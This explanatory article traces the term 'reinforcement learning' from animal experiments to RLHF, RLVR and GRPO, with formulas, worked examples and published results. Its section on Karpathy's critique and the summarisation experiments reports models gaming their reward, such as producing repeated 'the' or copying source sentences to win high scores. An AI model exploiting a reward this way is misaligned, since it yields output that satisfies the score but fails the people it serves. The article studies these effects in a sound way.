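# Is "reinforcement learning from feedback" the right name for how language models change in training and in use?

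## What is reinforcement learning, and where could it happen in a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for them. Engineers developed it for problems such as board games, robots and industrial control. They now also use it on language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. People use similar words when, after training is over, a user tells a chatbot that its answer was wrong and the next answer is better. Whether one name fits both depends on what the name means and on what changes inside the system in each case.

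### From cats and rats to matchboxes

The word "reinforcement" came to computing from the study of animals. The psychologist Edward Thorndike ran a series of experiments in the 1890s on how cats learn, as the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* recounts. His main conclusion, the Law of Effect, was that when an animal can respond to a situation in several ways, a response accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. He also thought that timing mattered a great deal. If turning a button opened the door of a box after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds,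 he wrote, a cat would learn fastest with the one-second delay and would almost certainly never learn with the 500-second delay.

Thorndike reasoned that if an animal responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, it must have changed in between. He gave hunger, fatigue and sleep as examples of temporary changes, and put learning at the permanent end of the range, next to growth and immunity.

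The term "reinforcement" seems to have entered this field later, with the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's lectures on conditioned reflexes in dogs. In *Internal inhibition (continued)*, Pavlov (1927) reinforces a signal such as a tone by following it, after a chosen interval, with something like food that triggers a reflex by itself. If the experimenter repeats the signal several times without the food, the response dies away, which Pavlov called extinction. Pavlov reinforced a link between two stimuli, and the dog, unlike Thorndike's cat with its button, did not have to do anything to get fed.

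B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist, applied the word "reinforcement" to actions. In the 1930s he put hungry rats in a box with a lever that released a food pellet, and he measured the strength of the behaviour by how often they pressed it. In *Science and Human Behavior*, he defined a reinforcer by its effect rather than by how pleasant it seems: "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces." To find out whether an event reinforces a response, the experimenter counts how often the response occurs, makes the event depend on it, and counts again. Skinner observed that we tend to guess what will reinforce others from what works on ourselves, and that the guess is often wrong. By his definition, a user who writes "well done" to a chatbot has reinforced a response only if the chatbot then gives that kind of response more often.

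Psychologists also came to require that the strengthening persist after the reinforcer is gone. A stimulus that only catches an animal's attention, or makes the animal livelier while the stimulus is present, does not count as a reinforcer.

Computer scientists picked up the idea early. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in which the machine makes random tentative choices, a pain signal cancels them, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position in the game. Each box held coloured beads, with a colour for every possible move. To choose a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used or removed them, depending on the result. If a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, red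 comes up half the time. If red leads to a win and the operator adds another red bead, red will come up three times in five.

Research on reinforcement learning then slowed for some years, partly because of confusion over terms. Around 1960, several pioneers of artificial neural networks wrote of rewards and punishments while building systems that learned from examples labeled with the right answers. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who resumed work on reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, consider that earlier work a different kind of learning described in borrowed terms. The idea for their project came from Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, they recalled Klopf's complaint that machine learning had turned into pattern recognition and had lost the idea of an agent that learns.

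### The textbook definition, and four tests

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which actions to take, so it has to discover which ones bring reward by trying them.

The definition uses four terms. The state is the learner's situation. An action is what the learner does there. The reward is a single number that comes back from the environment, which is everything outside the learner. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and it may give each action a probability, as it did with the beads. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training language models, uses a thermostat as an example in *Lecture 1*. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning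 it off, and the reward is positive when the room stays near its target temperature. One possible policy is to turn the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70 degrees Fahrenheit.

The aim is a high total of rewards over time, which researchers usually write as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and E means the average over everything that might happen when the learner follows the policy. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value.

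The definition yields four tests for anything that goes by the name:

1. The trial test. The learner tries actions of its own and gets its feedback on those.
2. The scoring test. Feedback says how good the action was, and does not show which action would have been right.
3. The improvement test. The rewards change the policy, so that the learner earns more reward when similar situations come up.
4. The delay test. Actions affect later situations, so the reward for an action may arrive long after it.

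Michie's matchboxes pass all four. The operator plays the moves that the beads determine, a win or a loss does not show which move was best, the beads in the boxes change, and an opening move gets its reward only when the game ends.

The scoring test is the main way to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. The correct answer is the same whatever the learner did, whereas a score depends entirely on what the learner did. A learner that gets a score of 6 can't tell from it whether another action would have scored 9. So a learner that receives only scores has to explore, even though this means making some bad choices. Sutton and Barto point out that this trade-off does not arise in supervised learning, at least in its pure form.

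The delay test is less strict than the others. Sutton and Barto call trial and error and delayed reward the two most important distinguishing features of their subject, but they say actions may affect later situations in "the most interesting and challenging cases", which implies that in simpler cases they don't. The simplest case is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several levers with unknown average payouts and pulls one at a time, trying to win as much as possible. No pull changes what the levers will pay next. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets a clue before each pull, such as a light whose colour corresponds to a particular set of payouts, and has to learn which lever is best for each colour. The long sum in the formula above then shrinks to a single term, the reward for this action in this situation.

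Bandit problems fail the delay test, but the textbook gives them a chapter as a simplified case of the reinforcement learning problem. It places contextual bandits halfway between the simple bandit and the full problem. A system that fails only the delay test is therefore a borderline case, and whether to call it reinforcement learning without qualification depends partly on how strictly one uses the term.

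Sutton and Barto use "reinforcement learning" for a kind of problem, the methods that solve it, and the field that studies both. They say that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes many confusions. Someone who says that a chatbot "does reinforcement learning" might mean that it faces a problem of that kind, or that a particular algorithm is changing it. Evidence for one claim may not support the other.

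### Tokens, weights and context

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

Two things determine those probabilities. One is the model's weights, the numbers inside it, of which Lambert counts billions to trillions in a modern model. The other is the context: all the text that the model has before it at that moment, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes or documents that the software has put in. In symbols, a model with weights θ computes

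p(next token | context; θ)

Training sets a model's weights. Wolfe's *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* lists the steps of ordinary supervised training. The model makes predictions on a small batch of data, and the training algorithm measures the error, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. These steps are then repeated. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, often over more than five trillion tokens. Shorter stages, including RLHF, then turn this text predictor into something that answers questions.

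Lambert shows the difference with a half-finished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A model fresh from pretraining completes it with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with the further training outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. The two models have the same context but different weights.

In ordinary use, a language model makes predictions as it does in training, but nothing measures its errors or adjusts its weights. The system stores many intermediate results while it runs, but it computes them from the weights and the context, and can discard and recompute them. So if a model with fixed weights gives a new answer to an old question, either the context or the random choice of tokens was different.

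That makes Thorndike's principle awkward to apply to a chatbot. He inferred that an animal had changed when it responded differently to the same situation. After a user corrects a chatbot, the situation is different because it now includes the correction. To apply the principle, we would have to decide whether the conversation is part of the "situation" or part of the "animal", which Thorndike didn't have to do with cats.

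The terms of reinforcement learning apply fairly easily to a language model. In Wolfe's version, the model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which then becomes part of the next state. The reward comes when the text is complete and a person, or a second model that imitates people's preferences, rates it. Lambert instead treats the whole answer as one action when he compares RLHF with classical reinforcement learning, and he describes the reward as "bandit-style". The same training run can therefore be described as a sequence of hundreds of actions or as a single action, and the result of the delay test depends on which description one picks.

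### One correction, four places

Suppose a user asks how far it is from London to Paris, and a chatbot answers that it is about 214 miles. The user replies, "that is wrong, use metric units". This message contains two kinds of feedback. "That is wrong" is a score, and it is too low because the distance was right. "Use metric units" is an instruction that describes a better answer. Such a message can have an effect in four places.

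The complaint always enters the current context. The software adds it to the conversation and runs the model on the question, first answer and complaint together. A competent model then gives a very high probability to tokens that make up "344 kilometres". If the user goes on to ask about Paris to Lyon, the answer will probably be in kilometres as well. The weights do not change. When the user starts a new conversation, the complaint is gone unless something has carried it over, and it had no effect on other users.

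In-context learning is the established name for a model's improvement on a task after it receives examples or feedback in its context, with no change to its weights. In the classic demonstration, a model receives a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, and supplies the French. Lambert credits GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with expanding the idea. Using the name does not commit anyone to a view on whether the process is learning in the sense Thorndike or Skinner meant.

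The message can also end up in an external memory. The software, often with the model's help, writes a short note such as "prefers metric units" and stores it outside the model. When the user starts a new conversation, the software fetches the note and places it in the context before the model responds. The note affects the model through the context, as the original message did, but it remains after the conversation ends. If the user deletes it, the model goes back to using miles. "Prefers metric units" would be too broad if the user only wanted kilometres for one school project, and a note has no effect if the software fails to fetch it.

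A third possibility is that the company running the chatbot logs the conversation and later uses it to train a new version. Staff or software can turn the exchange into a worked example, with the answer in kilometres as the one to imitate. They can turn it into a comparison in which the second answer is preferred to the first, or they can keep only a score that marks the first answer as a failure. The same message can therefore reach the training algorithm as a demonstration, a preference or a reward, and the scoring test gives different results for these. In each case, the weights that change are those of a successor, which may appear months later and serves everyone. The message is one among a great many, so there is usually no practical way to tell whether this complaint made any difference.

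Last, the system could change the weights of the model while it is in use. It would treat the complaint as a low reward and, before the next answer or soon after, adjust the weights to make miles less likely in such a context. The system would not need a note, and clearing the conversation would not undo the change. But if all users share one set of weights, a complaint from Lyon would also shift the answers that a driver in Ohio gets. Engineers can avoid this by giving each user a small private set of extra weights, which have to be stored, loaded and checked separately.

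These four differ widely in how often they occur. The context carries the message in every chat, because a chatbot could not hold a conversation otherwise. External memory is now common in consumer assistants, although users can often switch it off. Large developers also routinely train later versions on logged conversations, subject to each company's terms and the user's settings, but any given message may not be used. Live changes to the weights are rare. Researchers experiment with them, and a few specialised products retrain on their users' reactions quickly enough to come close, but developers of general-purpose chatbots usually test a fixed set of weights, release it, and leave it unchanged until the next version. If every conversation altered the weights, the developer would be running a model that nobody had tested in its current state, and some users would be altering it deliberately.

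## How does training on human feedback work, step by step?

RLHF changes a model's weights before release, in several stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned the pretrained model on example answers, trained a second model on people's comparisons of answers, and then trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly. Developers of the leading models now use more stages and publish much less about their training, but later recipes build on the same three operations.

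### Examples, then comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. They first wrote good answers to prompts, the requests that people send to a model. Some of the roughly 13,000 training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. The training algorithm then adjusted GPT-3's weights to make the contractors' answers more probable, token by token, as pretraining had done with existing text. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It fails both the trial test and the scoring test, because the model imitates the contractors' answers and gets no score for its own.

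In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from the fine-tuned model. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had found that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in artificial tests. Comparisons are not very consistent either, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

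### Turning choices into a number

The second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. OpenAI made it from a fine-tuned language model by removing the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and training the rest to output a score. The reward model had 6 billion weights, even for the largest InstructGPT, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the smaller size partly to save computing power and because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

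Nobody tells the reward model what number an answer deserves. It has only the choices to go on, so the developers need an assumption that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_a and r_b are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer's chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

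To fit the reward model, the training algorithm takes a pair in which a person chose answer w over answer l and computes the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

If the reward model scores w 1 point higher than the other response, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores w 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and the algorithm makes a larger correction. Training the reward model this way is ordinary supervised learning, with the contractors' choices as the correct answers.

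The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scale until the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. The size of a gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better the answer is. If 99 raters in 100 prefer the answer with tidier punctuation, the gap is log 99, or about 4.6. If another answer avoids a dangerous mistake, but only 73 raters in 100 notice and prefer it, the gap is about 1.

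Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can predict the preferences of people whose choices it wasn't trained on. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

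### The objective, and one step towards it

In the third step the language model becomes the policy, and the algorithm changes its weights so that its answers earn higher rewards. The objective has a second term:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward when the model with weights θ answers prompts x with its own answers y. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the new model gives. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. The developers choose the number β, which sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

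Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards any text that happens to get a high score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, included it to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate, and to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task. They asked people to pick the most positive and happy continuation of a story, and relied on the penalty to keep the story coherent and on topic. For InstructGPT, OpenAI found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French, and greatly reduced the damage by adding a further term that mixed in some ordinary pretraining.

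The optimisation itself is a long series of small steps. For each one, the software draws a prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes that answer more probable or less probable. In symbols:

θ ← θ + α · m · ∇θ log π_θ(y|x)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the probability of answer y. The step size α is small. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the multiplier m as the reward minus the penalty for this answer, r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). In practice the algorithm also subtracts a baseline, roughly the model's average score on this prompt, which makes the steps less noisy without changing their average direction. The answer becomes more likely if m is positive, meaning it scored better than expected, and less likely if m is negative.

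In a toy example, a model can give only three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the average reward is 0.5. The model has one adjustable number per answer, and the step size is 0.1. At the first step the penalty is zero, because the model has not changed yet. If the model gives answer C, m is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability of C rises to about 12% while that of A falls to about 58%. If the model gives answer A instead, m is −0.5 and the probability of A falls to about 59%.

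A real language model uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so a training step that makes one clear, polite answer more likely also shifts the probabilities of similar answers to other prompts. Developers rely on this because users will send prompts that never came up in training.

OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It extends the basic step with another network, the value model, which estimates the baseline as the language model generates its answer, and it limits how much any single update can change the probabilities. Training therefore holds four models in memory at once: the model being trained, the reward model, the value model and the frozen copy of the starting model.

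### Where the steps lead

If training could run until nothing more was to be gained, the result would have a simple form. Ziegler and colleagues stated it in 2019, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, later built a training method on it. For a single prompt, write the objective as one sum over all possible answers:

J = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

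Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The products π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z, and divide each by Z to get a proper distribution π*. Then

J = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same. So the best possible policy is

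π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β). For the three answers, with β at 1:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The products add up to about 2.15, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. C has the highest reward but is still not the most likely answer, because its starting probability was so low. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to about 1.06, with a divergence of about 0.30, so the objective is about 0.77. A model that always answered C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 10, about 2.3, so its objective would be about −0.3, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

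The result depends heavily on β. At 0.5, C would get about 66% of the probability. At 10, the three answers would get about 57%, 31% and 12%, close to their starting probabilities. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero for any β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so training approximately updates the prior on that evidence.

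Nobody can compute the table for a real model. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 different texts. The algorithm therefore has to sample answers and take small steps, and it may stop before reaching the best achievable reward. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate that reward, their policies were still significantly below it after 2 million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

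### The raters are absent

The data for InstructGPT's further training came from customers, who wrote prompts, and a separate group of contractors, who ranked answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misjudged what a customer wanted. The last step, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Neither group reacted to the answers that changed the model's weights in this step, and the contractors' rankings affected it only through the reward model.

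For the story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 human comparisons, while the policy generated 2 million continuations in training, or 400 for each comparison. Having people judge every continuation would be far too slow and expensive.

Some researchers have collected human comparisons while training ran. Christiano and colleagues did this, as did Ziegler and colleagues in some experiments, where they paused the run whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Even then, the algorithm updated the policy on the reward model's predictions. Ziegler and colleagues found this hard to debug, and by the time they identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches,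 sending large sets of comparisons to raters, retraining on everything collected so far, and repeating the process.

Mistakes also occurred when raters kept labelling throughout training. The summarisation models that Ziegler and colleagues trained this way learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles. Raters liked these summaries, and the researchers suspected that some were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

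All this complicates any comparison with Skinner's rats, which got a food pellet after pressing a lever. In RLHF, another model scores the language model's answer, and that scoring model was fitted to people's opinions of other answers.

### How the name arose

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", proposed an early ancestor of the method in which a person was present throughout, watching a program act and signalling approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict those signals and chose whichever action it predicted would bring the most approval right away. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), volunteers spent about 15 minutes teaching such a program to play Tetris. Their instructions described this as training "through positive and negative reinforcement", where "reinforcement"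 meant the person's signal, much as an animal trainer would use the word.

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. Their raters compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, covering less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximised the predicted reward, so "reinforcement" in the paper's title comes from the name of the algorithm. The title has "human preferences" where we would now expect "human feedback", although the paper describes some earlier work, including Knox and Stone's, as "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback".

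Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, still describing it in terms of preferences. Stiennon and colleagues put "human feedback" in their title a year later. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. The abbreviation RLHF was in print by March 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues used it for their own method and for the papers of 2017 and 2020. It is unclear who coined it. Ouyang and colleagues' results helped make the method popular, because raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI named RLHF as the training method when it announced ChatGPT that November, which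 made the term widely known.

### RLHF beside training on checkable answers

In some fields, a program can check an answer directly, by comparing a calculation with the known result or by running tests on code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a check instead of RLHF's reward model, so it needs no human raters. It otherwise takes the same kind of step: sample an answer, score it, and change its probability.

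Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one component of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. In his account, supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, RLHF shapes style and the subtler things people like in an answer, and RLVR improves performance on problems with checkable solutions. Most innovation is now in RLVR. Two published recipes show the shift. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that Lambert worked on, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, had a long RLVR run on reasoning problems, followed by a final stage that used reward models fitted to preferences alongside more checkable problems.

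Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their full training recipes, so the balance of methods behind their latest models is partly guesswork. In the slides for *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), Lambert judges that developers are using more computing power at every stage, with a growing share going to RLVR, while work on human preferences continues more slowly and with less attention. The "human" in the name has also become less accurate because, he notes, AI models now supply much of the feedback that originally came from people comparing answers.

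## Is training on feedback really reinforcement learning?

Researchers also dispute the term "reinforcement learning". Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, made the best-known complaint in a 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. Others have since argued that even training on checkable answers is mostly imitation. The critics generally accept that the training works, but they object to the name and to what it leads people to expect from the training.

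### A reward that imitates taste

Karpathy compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo played games and trained on whether it won. With RLHF, it would have been trained to reach positions that scored highly on a reward model fitted to perhaps 100,000 human choices between pairs of board positions.

He thought this would go badly for two reasons. People's taste in positions might not match what wins games. Worse, the program would soon reach positions unlike any in the comparisons, and some of these would get a very high score by accident. Language models have the same problem. Karpathy wrote that after too much RLHF, a model may start to answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the", because the reward model gives this an excellent score. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data,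 but further training produces new ones, so they stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

This is a good argument that RLHF is weak, but a less convincing one that it isn't reinforcement learning, because none of the four tests depends on where the reward comes from. The scoring test requires a number that rates the action, and a reward model supplies one. Christiano and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train programs to play Atari games on predicted preferences, and it would be odd to say that the algorithm became something else because the score came from a different source. Even a useless answer like "The the the the" fits the definition. The model tried it, received a high score, and then gave it more often, so the score reinforced the answer by Skinner's criterion.

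The objection also applies mainly to RLHF. In the same post, Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale, because few tasks have a reward as clear as winning a game. RLVR has since supplied much clearer rewards in mathematics and programming, but not for some of his other examples, such as telling a joke or summarising an article. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Karpathy later called the reward functions used in RL "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, but still considered this kind of training better than imitation and expected its use to grow.

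### From many steps to one

A more technical objection also applies to RLVR. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) examines the mathematical description DeepSeek used for R1. In that description, the state is the text so far, each token is an action that extends it, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 or 0 when the answer is complete.

Samineni and colleagues single out two assumptions. The first is that the state consists only of the prompt and the model's own previous actions, so nothing outside the model changes the state before the final check. A robot's foot can slip and a Go opponent can make a surprising move, but the token a model chooses is always added to the end of the text. The second is that every token in an answer gets an equal share of the credit, so the algorithm doesn't try to distinguish one brilliant step in a long solution from thirty routine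 ones.

Under both assumptions, they argue, it makes no difference whether the model takes a thousand small actions or one large one. The prompt is the clue, each complete answer is a lever, and the result of the check is the payout, which makes the problem a contextual bandit with an enormous number of levers. Lambert similarly points out that RLHF draws its prompts from a fixed collection, so the answer to one prompt doesn't affect which comes next.

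They then look at the algorithm. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dispenses with PPO's value model. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose a model writes four answers to a sum, and the checker gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73, and each wrong answer would have had −0.58. Rare successes therefore get a larger push. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, there is no spread and the group contributes nothing.

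The full objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. It also clips that ratio, as PPO does, and subtracts a KL penalty. Samineni and colleagues drop the penalty, on the grounds that other studies had found it made little difference, and assume that the ratios stay within the clipping limits. Since all tokens in an answer share one advantage, it can move outside the sum over tokens. At the start of an update, when the old and new probabilities are still equal, the direction of the change is

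(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / |oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇θ log π_θ(token t of answer i)

where G is the number of answers in the group and |oᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens. The last factor is the same one that supervised fine-tuning uses to make a contractor's answer more probable. In the example with two right answers, the update makes answers 1 and 4 more probable, as if they were model solutions to imitate, and makes answers 2 and 3 less probable.

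Samineni and colleagues call the resulting procedure filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning: sample answers from the current model, use the checker to sort them, train on them, and repeat. They tested it against GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, where the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. These are the percentages of test problems solved by two small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba:

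| Training | 0.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 0.5 billion weights, Countdown | 1.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 1.5 billion weights, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

The version that uses both kinds of answer comes close to GRPO in three of the four columns and falls about 5 points short in the last. It also roughly matches GRPO and PPO on GSM8K with larger models. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, it scores 91.5%, compared with 92.1% for GRPO and 91.8% for PPO.

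Sharing credit equally also weakens the penalty on each token of a longer wrong answer, because the formula divides the advantage by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 200 tokens gets a push of −0.005 per token, and one of 400 tokens gets half that. On Countdown, wrong answers grew much longer during training under GRPO and under the version that used both correct and wrong answers, but not under the version that used correct answers alone. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of R1's answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

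So the reduction explains something real about how these models behave, but it doesn't rule out the name, because an equivalence holds in both directions. The "supervised fine-tuning" here is unusual. The model writes the answers itself, and the checker marks each one right or wrong without ever showing a better solution. The marks then change the model's probabilities. That is enough to meet the trial, scoring and improvement tests, and the update is the ordinary step of reinforcement learning with simpler weights. Sharing credit equally doesn't disqualify it either. After a game of noughts and crosses, Michie's operator rewarded or punished every matchbox used in it, whether or not its move had mattered.

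The objection's remaining point, about bandits, is correct. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also describe RLVR as a contextual bandit, a simplified setting. But the field's own textbook includes bandits, so this description makes the name more exact without contradicting it.

### What plain imitation lacks

Unlike the fine-tuning that OpenAI did on its contractors' answers, this procedure uses wrong answers as well as right ones, and the answers come fresh from the current model.

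A model that only imitates can't learn from a wrong answer. But giving that answer a negative advantage in training makes it less likely and makes other answers more likely, including correct solutions that the model hasn't tried yet. That helps if the alternatives are reasonably good. On GSM8K, training on wrong answers alone did about as well as the other versions. On Countdown it solved nothing, probably because there are so many wrong ways to combine the numbers that making one less likely mostly makes other wrong ones more likely. In runs that also used correct answers, the negative terms raised the larger Qwen model's score on Countdown by 12 points but lowered the smaller one's by 6.

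Fresh answers keep the training aimed at what the model currently does. A fixed set of worked solutions cannot include mistakes that the model will only start to make later. Fresh answers also affect how much of its earlier abilities the model keeps, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured in *RL's Razor*. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, either by supervised fine-tuning or by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on unrelated tasks such as general knowledge and programming. As the new skill improved, performance on the old tasks hardly changed with GRPO but fell substantially with fine-tuning, most of all when the new skill was mathematics.

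A toy experiment with handwritten digits illustrates their explanation. A small network was trained to classify digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Suppose the network already tends to label a picture of a 4 as "4". Reinforcement learning rewards that answer, so the network doesn't have to change much. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary set of correct labels might teach it to answer "0" instead, which is equally correct but much further from its starting behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting very well in the toy experiment (an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit) and fairly well in the language models (0.71).

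They also compared methods that differed in whether they sampled from the current model and whether they used wrong answers. They found that sampling from the current model kept the changes small. Another group, working at the same time, had attributed this to the use of wrong answers.

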